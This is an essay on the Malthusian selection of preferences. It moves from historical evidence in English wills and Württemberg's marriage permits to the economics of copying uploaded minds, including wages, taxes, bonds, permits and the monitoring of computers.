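*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models how natural selection changes what people want. Suppose two kinds of family live on the same land. One kind eats everything it grows, while the other saves part of each harvest to leave its children more animals and tools. The savers' children produce more, so they can raise more children of their own. The population grows until income is so low that the savers only just replace themselves, and at that income the other families die out. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

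Without crowding, both kinds of family could keep growing, and the spenders would merely become a smaller share of the population.

The winners in this model save at what economists call the golden rule rate, which gives every generation the highest consumption that can last, rather than saving as much as they can. Real people often save less. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that saving in rich Western countries is well below that rate. Late marriage also fits the model poorly. If children inherited their parents' attitudes, couples who married early at any wage should have displaced those who waited, yet western Europeans married late for more than three centuries. Either selection was slow, or children did not reliably take after their parents, or late marriage had advantages that made up for the lost births.

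### Rich men's children

In the chapter *Malthus and Darwin*, Gregory Clark looked for signs of selection in 2,731 English wills from 1580 to 1640 that give information on children. Men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while those who left £1,000 or more had over four. Children missing from poor men's wills are unlikely to explain the difference, because poor men would probably have omitted daughters first, and the wills name sons and daughters in almost exactly the expected proportion. According to *Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006), the link between wealth and surviving children seems to go back to at least 1250. The highest nobility was an exception, because so many of its members died violently.

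The economy was nearly static, so many sons of rich men had to move down in society. Clark estimates that men with more than £500 made up 7.9 per cent of one generation in Suffolk and fathered 13.1 per cent of the next. Three-fifths of the men left no will, and Clark assumed that they had as many children as the poorest men who left one. In *A Farewell to Alms*, he argued that the sons who moved down spread patience, hard work and similar habits through English society, by upbringing or perhaps by genes, and so helped cause the industrial revolution.

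*Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England* (de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf, 2019) disputes that the upper classes had the most descendants. It uses registers from 26 parishes and takes into account people who never married or had no children. About 68 per cent of upper-class daughters married, compared with about 80 per cent of poorer ones, and upper-class couples were more often childless. Traders and farmers had the most surviving children, on average 0.23 more than the upper class and 0.14 more than the poor, though the difference from the poor was too small to be statistically reliable.

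These results contradict Clark's less than they seem to. His figures already include bachelors who left wills. He also ranks men by wealth, while de la Croix and colleagues rank families by occupation, and a prosperous farmer could be richer than a merchant. Under either ranking, small differences add up over generations. De la Croix and colleagues estimate that the middle class would grow from 13.7 to 23.6 per cent of the population in ten generations.

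Clark's argument is weaker on whether sons inherited the habits that made their fathers rich. Bowles (2007), in *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, cites an average correlation of only 0.13 between the personalities of parents and children. Suppose a man is more patient than 84 per cent of his neighbours. With that correlation, his son will on average be more patient than about 55 per cent, and his grandson than about 51 per cent if upbringing alone passes the trait on. Personality also explains only about 4 per cent of the differences in people's earnings, so selection for wealth would have selected only weakly for patience. Bowles's figures describe modern people, but there is little reason to think that medieval children resembled their parents far more closely.

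McCloskey (2008), in *'You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me'*, adds that Clark never calculates how much the higher birth rate of the rich could have changed the country's values. People also learn values from outside the family. Benjamin Franklin, for example, said that a book by Daniel Defoe had influenced him. Clark makes a good case that richer commoners left more children, but he doesn't show that this spread their values.

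### When selection reverses

Clark built on a theory in which selection causes modern growth. *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (Galor and Moav, 2002) presents a model in which some parents care more than others about their children's education, and children inherit this preference unchanged. While most people live near subsistence, educated children earn so much more that families who value education also have more descendants. As these families become more common, technology improves faster, until education is worthwhile for every family and the economy takes off. Once people are no longer close to subsistence, selection reverses, because families that spend less on each child can have more children.

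In *Economic growth and evolution*, the economist Jason Collins and two colleagues simulated this model. Families that value education never exceeded 5 per cent of the population, yet this was enough to start rapid growth after about 45 generations. The researchers then added a few families with almost no interest in education. After the takeoff, these families grew to more than 90 per cent of the population. Technological progress stopped, and income eventually fell back to subsistence.

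A very small minority can therefore return an economy to the Malthusian trap if children inherit preferences perfectly. Human children don't, and Galor and Moav concede that the historical evidence for their theory is mostly anecdotal. But copies come close to the perfect inheritance the model assumes.

### Selection at economic speed

Hanson cited Hansson and Stuart in his 1994 article, and in *Evolved Preferences* (1997) he recommended their paper to readers who wondered whether our descendants will want what we want. He thought the world now changes too fast for natural selection to keep up in ordinary humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century, but that is only about four generations.

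Copying removes both obstacles that slow selection among humans. A copy starts with all of the original's values, so if a mind is more willing to work than 84 per cent of people, its copies are just as willing. And a copy can be copied as soon as another computer is available. The copies of the lawyer in the opening example double in number 20 times in less than a year, while 20 human generations take about five centuries.

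Falling wages then do the selecting, and Hanson expected the few initial uploads with the most extreme values to dominate the population soon.

Lenders could speed this up by choosing the minds willing to work for the least from the start. Suppose hardware costs $10,000 a year, including repayments on the loan that bought it, and the wage is $16,000. A copy that insists on keeping $5,000 has $1,000 to spare, while one that needs only $2,000 has $4,000 to spare. If the wage falls to $14,000, only the second copy can keep up its payments. A lender who expects wages to fall will therefore refuse the first copy a loan even while it can still cover its costs.

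Hanson also mentions a more sinister method, in which someone saves a mind, tries a drug or even torture on it, and starts again from the saved state until one version accepts worse terms. He does not advocate this. He thinks somebody would probably do it if it worked, but he suspects that people's values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

### Wealth, not numbers

According to Hanson, selection would in the long run favour the minds whose choices earn their family of copies the highest return on its wealth, because wealth pays for new copies. It would not favour the minds that copy themselves most eagerly or live most cheaply.

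Suppose three families start with $1 million each. One makes copies only when it expects them to be profitable, and its wealth grows by 20 per cent a year. Another dislikes being copied and keeps its money in bonds that earn 5 per cent a year. A third likes having copies of itself so much that it makes them at a loss, and its wealth shrinks by 10 per cent a year. The third family may be the largest at first, but after ten years it has only $350,000. The family with bonds has $1.6 million, and the one that copied for profit has $6.2 million.

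A family that follows this strategy will pay for rest, training or leisure if they raise its long-run earnings. It will also take risks with individual copies. Suppose it sends 1,000 copies into a new trade, where each has a one in ten chance of earning 20 times its cost. About 900 fail and face eviction, but the family doubles its money. A family unwilling to lose so many members would miss the opportunity.

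A family that staked its whole fortune on a single attempt at the same odds would be ruined nine times out of ten. Hanson therefore expects evolved values to be roughly logarithmic in short-run returns, so that losing half of the family's wealth matters as much as doubling it. Such minds would be careful with the family's money even though they would be calm about losing a copy.

### Work without play

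In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) warned that competition of this kind could eliminate most of what makes life worth living. Humour, art, sport and friendship suited our ancestors' circumstances, but they may not help copies compete. In a scenario he calls All-Work-And-No-Fun, the most successful minds do nothing but intense, repetitive work. They are conscious, but their lives contain little of value.

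In his other scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, even consciousness disappears. Copies buy abilities such as arithmetic and language from specialised modules that engineers have extracted from other minds. Later they also buy decisions about their own lives. A copy that still does everything itself loses business to cheaper rivals. Eventually the economy might consist entirely of modules that experience nothing, with nobody left to enjoy its wealth.

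Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Much animal display serves to attract mates, which copies don't need. An auditor could also examine a mind directly, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. The loss of play is easier to imagine than the loss of consciousness, because people already differ in how much they care about leisure. Selection among complete copies could therefore make playful minds rarer. But if emulations are conscious, such selection could not remove consciousness, since every complete copy would be conscious too. For consciousness to be lost, somebody would have to take minds apart and find that the pieces worked more efficiently on their own. Bostrom says they might not, because a language module may have to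 fit closely with the rest of the mind. Hanson's argument does not cover this case, since he expected the upload era to end once engineers could split or merge minds.

Playful minds could also survive as a shrinking share of the population, keeping their numbers and wealth if their property is secure. Hanson tells people who don't want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom considers even this outcome a disaster, because the other minds would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the property of less productive minds would stay safe from more powerful ones.

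### The limits of the starting pool

Among animals, mutations keep supplying new variants for selection to work on. Software copies need not vary, because a check could confirm that each copy is identical to the original before it runs, as Bostrom notes. Selection would then stop once the capable minds willing to work for the least had displaced the others in the original pool. If engineers scanned 1,000 people at random, the chance that the pool included someone with a one-in-a-million willingness to work for little would be only about one in a thousand.

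Employers would select for ability as well as willingness to live on little. About 8,000 of the world's eight billion people have one-in-a-million willingness. But if the job also needs one-in-a-million ability, and the two traits are unrelated, the chance that even one person has both is less than 1 per cent. Employers would have to accept less of one trait to get more of the other. If hardware costs $10,000 a year, a copy that wants $5,000 for itself costs $15,000, and one that wants $2,000 costs $12,000. The two are equally good value if the more demanding copy does 25 per cent more work. Very able minds could therefore survive the competition without being especially willing to live on little.

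Bostrom thinks the limited pool offers little protection, because it would surely include some people who would copy themselves freely and give up leisure to get ahead. If such people are common, wages can fall with hardly any selection. If 100,000 lawyers in the opening example had accepted $12,000, rather than just one lawyer, they would have had a million copies between them in about two months. But those copies would come from many different people and have values much closer to ordinary ones, so a fall in wages would not by itself show that values had changed.

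Values can also change after copying, as copies age, learn and influence one another. Hanson expected this drift to set the pace of selection once the most willing originals dominated. Lenders could look for copies that had become cheaper to employ, while minds that wanted to keep their values might try to prevent the drift. Bostrom suggests that an upload could appoint a copy of itself as an overseer that could reverse changes the upload would not have approved beforehand. The overseer would need its own hardware, which would put the upload at some disadvantage.

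### What owners want

So far we have assumed that minds decide whether to be copied. If an owner decides instead, the owner's preferences matter more than the mind's, and a mind that hates its work can end up with as many copies as one that loves it.

An owner may still prefer willing workers because they need less supervision. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18* mention that AI minds might live much like slaves and that selection might favour those that like it. The notes leave open whether emulations would be happy working all the time, which depends partly on whether happiness makes them work harder.

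The limited pool of human originals also matters less for AI systems, because a developer can try to train a system to want whatever makes it most useful, without having to find a person who already wants it.

Some owners might care about more than profit and pay for copies that spend their time on music or conversation. These owners would accumulate wealth more slowly than their rivals, so selection could act on owners instead of on minds. Bostrom makes the same argument about countries that protect play even though it lowers output, and concludes that only a world-level authority could protect play permanently.

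But an owner can fall behind and still have plenty to spend. Someone with $100 million who earns 5 per cent a year could reinvest four-fifths of the income and spend the remaining $1 million a year on copies that do no paid work. At $12,000 a year each, that would support 83 copies, as long as the owner's property was secure and they still wanted to pay.

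## Control over copying as a preventive check

A farming couple who had another child paid for most of its food and training. Once grown, the child competed for work and lowered everyone's wages slightly, but the parents bore almost none of that cost. Someone who orders a copy of a mind can bear even less of the total cost, because they may neither support the copy nor live on a wage.

### Who gains from one more copy

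Suppose a million copies each earn $15,000 a year and cost $12,000 a year to run and keep productive. The land share is 0.49, as in the farm economy. One more copy adds $15,000 a year to output, which leaves $3,000 after its costs. It also lowers every other copy's wage by about three-quarters of a cent, or $7,350 a year in total. The owners of land, or of whatever else is scarce, gain that amount because labour is cheaper.

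A mind that decides for itself whether to be copied loses less than a cent, while its copy gets the $3,000. Requiring the mind's consent therefore does little to protect other workers, and it may not protect the copies either. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers.

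An owner that can copy a mind without asking keeps the $3,000. The fall in wages matters to this owner only if it also hires out many other copies. An owner with half the market would lose $3,675 on its other copies, so it would not make another. A landowner with no copies gains from every copy that anyone makes.

Lenders collect interest from the $3,000. Each new copy makes it slightly harder for earlier borrowers to repay, but other lenders may hold most of those loans. Hanson suggested that lenders might make one loan to a whole family of copies. The family would then have a reason to restrain members whose copying lowered the others' pay.

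A state that taxes all income at 20 per cent collects $3,000 from the additional output, no matter who loses wages. Voters who live on wages might still demand limits on copying, but copies might vote too, and the minds that copied themselves most could then repeal them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies.

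### Permission to marry in Württemberg

In Württemberg, a state in south-western Germany, the people who would have to compete with a new household could prevent it from forming. Couples needed their community council's permission to marry, whereas elsewhere in western Europe they married late mainly by custom. The council had to believe that the couple could support themselves, usually from inherited land or a craft. Guilds, which controlled entry to most crafts, could object that a trade was full. From 1800 the state increasingly wrote these controls into law.

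Guinnane and Ogilvie (2008), in *Institutions and Demographic Responses to Shocks*, measured how grain prices affected marriages in two communities, Wildberg and Ebhausen. Between 1740 and 1789, a 10 per cent rise in prices reduced marriages in Wildberg over the next four years by 7.8 per cent of a normal year's total. The reduction was 6.1 per cent in France, 2.0 per cent in Ebhausen and 1.1 per cent in England.

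These figures are weak evidence that the controls made marriage more sensitive to hard times. Marriages in Ebhausen, which had the same controls as Wildberg, responded less than those in France, which had none, and Wildberg had only about 13 weddings a year. The response to deaths is more informative. In eighteenth-century Wildberg, a 10 per cent rise in the death rate increased marriages over four years by about 8 per cent of a normal year's total, far more than in France or England. Couples were waiting for someone to die and leave a farm or workshop free, so the controls worked rather like a quota on households.

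They limited total population much less. Births in the two communities did not respond detectably to prices in the eighteenth century. Couples who married had about one child every two years while the wife was in her twenties. Württemberg's population doubled between 1700 and 1797, though part of this was recovery from earlier wars. Guinnane and Ogilvie conclude in *A Two-Tiered Demographic System* (2013) that the net effect on population growth may have been similar to that of England's informal restraint.

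The controls hurt the poor most. By 1800, 22 per cent of Wildberg's women never married. Guilds and councils kept these women out of most trades, so many of them spun yarn at piece rates, which the weavers' guilds kept low. Men who could not marry often emigrated. Communities also expelled people without local citizenship when food was short. In 1660 a Wildberg citizen complained that women living on their own were grabbing everything in the market, and the community ordered a house-to-house search for them. Guinnane and Ogilvie think the controls kept Württemberg poor, because the same councils and guilds obstructed new kinds of work.

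Some historians doubt that the marriage laws had much effect, since officials rejected only about 6 per cent of applications in one study. But couples who expected a refusal may never have applied. Württemberg relaxed the rules from 1862 and abolished them at the start of 1871. Marriages then rose sharply in all three communities that Guinnane and Ogilvie studied, and the share of children born outside marriage fell by about half. The Franco-Prussian War may have delayed some of these weddings, but that does not explain why illegitimacy stayed low for the rest of the century.

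### Bans and permits

The floor wage no longer determines what employers pay when new copies are banned or limited to a fixed number of permits. If permits are scarce enough, a copy's work might sell for $60,000 a year while the copy costs $12,000 to run. The other $48,000 goes to the permit holder. If the copy's owner holds the permit, the copy may still receive only $12,000.

Owners could get around a limit on the number of minds by running each one faster. If the cost of running a copy is proportional to its speed, one copy at ten times normal speed does the work of ten for the same cost but needs only one permit. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, so an effective limit would have to apply to computing power.

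Owners could also make copies secretly. A state that found them would face a problem like the one Württemberg had with illegitimate children, because the copies would already exist and would have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains votes by making them.

### A tax on copies

Hanson preferred a tax to a ban, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose from copying. He argued that total wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. If each copy paid $3,000 a year in tax, the floor wage would rise from $12,000 to $15,000, which would help humans who compete for the same jobs. If the land share is 0.49, employers would hire 37 per cent fewer copies in response to this 25 per cent rise. Each copy would still keep only $12,000 after tax. Hanson acknowledged that,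 if we count every copy as a person, this is a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich.

Sharing the proceeds equally among the copies would remove that objection but also cancel the tax's effect. Each copy would get its $3,000 back, so copying would become attractive again and the wage would fall to $12,000. The tax can restrain copying only if the proceeds go to people whose numbers copying cannot increase, such as biological humans.

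A guaranteed income for every mind has the same weakness. Bostrom argues that it would quickly bankrupt any state that allowed unlimited copying. A budget of $1 trillion a year could pay $12,000 each to 83 million copies. A million copies doubling every 28 days would reach that number in about six months. Shulman and Bostrom point out that dividing a fixed budget equally would eventually leave humans with less than they need to live. Dividing it by need would also favour the copies, if the money that keeps a human alive for a day supports a digital mind for a year.

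As with permits, owners could avoid a tax on each copy by running fewer copies faster. They could also move the work to a country without the tax. Hanson warned against especially heavy taxes because he thought uploads would be less likely to revolt if they were well integrated into society.

### A minimum wage

A minimum wage of $15,000 also makes copies more expensive to hire, but a copy with a job keeps the additional $3,000. The higher pay encourages more copying even though there are fewer jobs. If copies have to keep running while they look for work, their number can grow until one in five is unemployed, because the average income of all copies is then 80 per cent of $15,000, which is the old floor of $12,000.

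An owner could obey the minimum wage law and take the money back by charging the copy $3,000 more for its computer. The law would also have to define an hour of work. A copy running at ten times normal speed experiences ten hours of work in one hour of clock time, so a minimum wage per clock hour would pay it a tenth as much for each hour it experienced as a copy running at normal speed. Bostrom and Shulman note that minimum wage laws may have to apply inside computers once most people live and work there.

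### An endowment for each new copy

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They argue that if such a rule would be acceptable for these humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

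The bond would reverse Hanson's arrangement, in which a copy starts life in debt. At 5 per cent interest, a $240,000 bond would cover a copy's costs of $12,000 a year indefinitely. The copy could turn down bad jobs, and a fall in wages would not threaten its existence. But if interest rates fell to 1 per cent, the same bond would yield only $2,400 a year.

Investors could defeat the rule by posting the bond in exchange for all of the copy's wages. The copy would live on the interest, and the investor would earn at least 5 per cent as long as the wage was at least $12,000, so the bond would not change the floor wage. If the law forbade such contracts, only someone willing to give away $240,000 could make a copy. That would be a strong preventive check, but it would reserve reproduction for those with property, as the test in Württemberg did.

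### Agreements among families of copies

Families of copies may limit their own numbers to protect their pay, but the effect on wages depends on how many families compete. If all families are equally large and equally skilled, and each decides how many copies to make by counting only its own members' losses, the wage settles at:

wage = cost of a copy / (1 − α / number of families)

| Number of families | Wage, if a copy costs $12,000 and α is 0.49 |
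|---|---|
| 1 | $23,500 |
| 2 | $15,900 |
| 10 | $12,600 |
| 100 | $12,060 |

Ten families could reach $23,500 by acting as one, but each would be tempted to cheat, because one more copy would earn its family about $11,500 above its cost and reduce the other members' total pay by only about $1,150. Newly scanned minds could also enter the market without joining the agreement. If Hanson is right that a few hundred originals would supply most of the workforce, families deciding separately would hardly raise the wage, unless a few families dominated each trade.

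### Whether one country could act alone

Hanson argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploads, because some other country would develop them. Even a world government might miss secret copying. He thought delay would make the eventual change more sudden and unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else could compete.

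Bostrom's argument about countries that protect play also applies to limits on copying. A country with such limits gives up some output, and countries that care only about output outgrow it. The first country may drop its limits before its rivals overtake it, because it expects to be overtaken. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep control in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine.

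The gap between countries could open quickly. If a restrictive country and its rival start with equal economies, and the first doubles every year while the second doubles every month, as Hanson expects for an economy of emulations, the rival's will be about 2,000 times larger after a year. The smaller country would not necessarily have to give in, since small countries can survive beside large ones, but its safety would depend on the rival's restraint. Bostrom points out that the rival could also claim unowned resources.

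Württemberg kept its controls for more than two centuries even though other countries without them grew richer. Local limits can therefore last a long time when competitors grow at human speed. Emigration also relieved the pressure, because many of those excluded by the rules left. The controls ended when Württemberg joined the German Empire and adopted its more liberal marriage law.

A singleton would also be dangerous because, as Bostrom acknowledges, an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a post on Hanson's blog, criticises people who want strong limits on all reproduction to prevent selection. It argues that they seem committed to letting culture drift whatever the consequences, and that they expect governments to manage them.

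### Policing computers instead of births

Limits on copying might nevertheless be easier to enforce than limits on births. A couple can have a child without any equipment, and even Württemberg's councils could not prevent illegitimate births. A copy needs a computer and constant power. In the earlier example, a machine for one copy costs $30,000 and uses $1,000 of power a year. A million copies would need $30 billion worth of machines and, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Inspectors could look for chip factories, large orders of machines and power lines. An agreement among the few countries able to make suitable chips might be enough at first.

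This advantage could disappear as hardware improves. Hanson calculated in 1994 that an upload built with advanced nanotechnology might run about 260 times faster than a human on 16 watts. Ten kilowatts, which an ordinary house might draw, could then power 625 such minds, doing the work of more than 160,000 at human speed. Better software could also let existing machines run more copies without new purchases that inspectors could notice.

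Counting machines would not show what they were running, since the same data centre could forecast the weather or run a million digital lawyers. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to monitor any computer capable of running digital minds, including private ones. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of the inspection. The inspector's code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. But they warn that wider use of cryptography might make some activities easier to hide.
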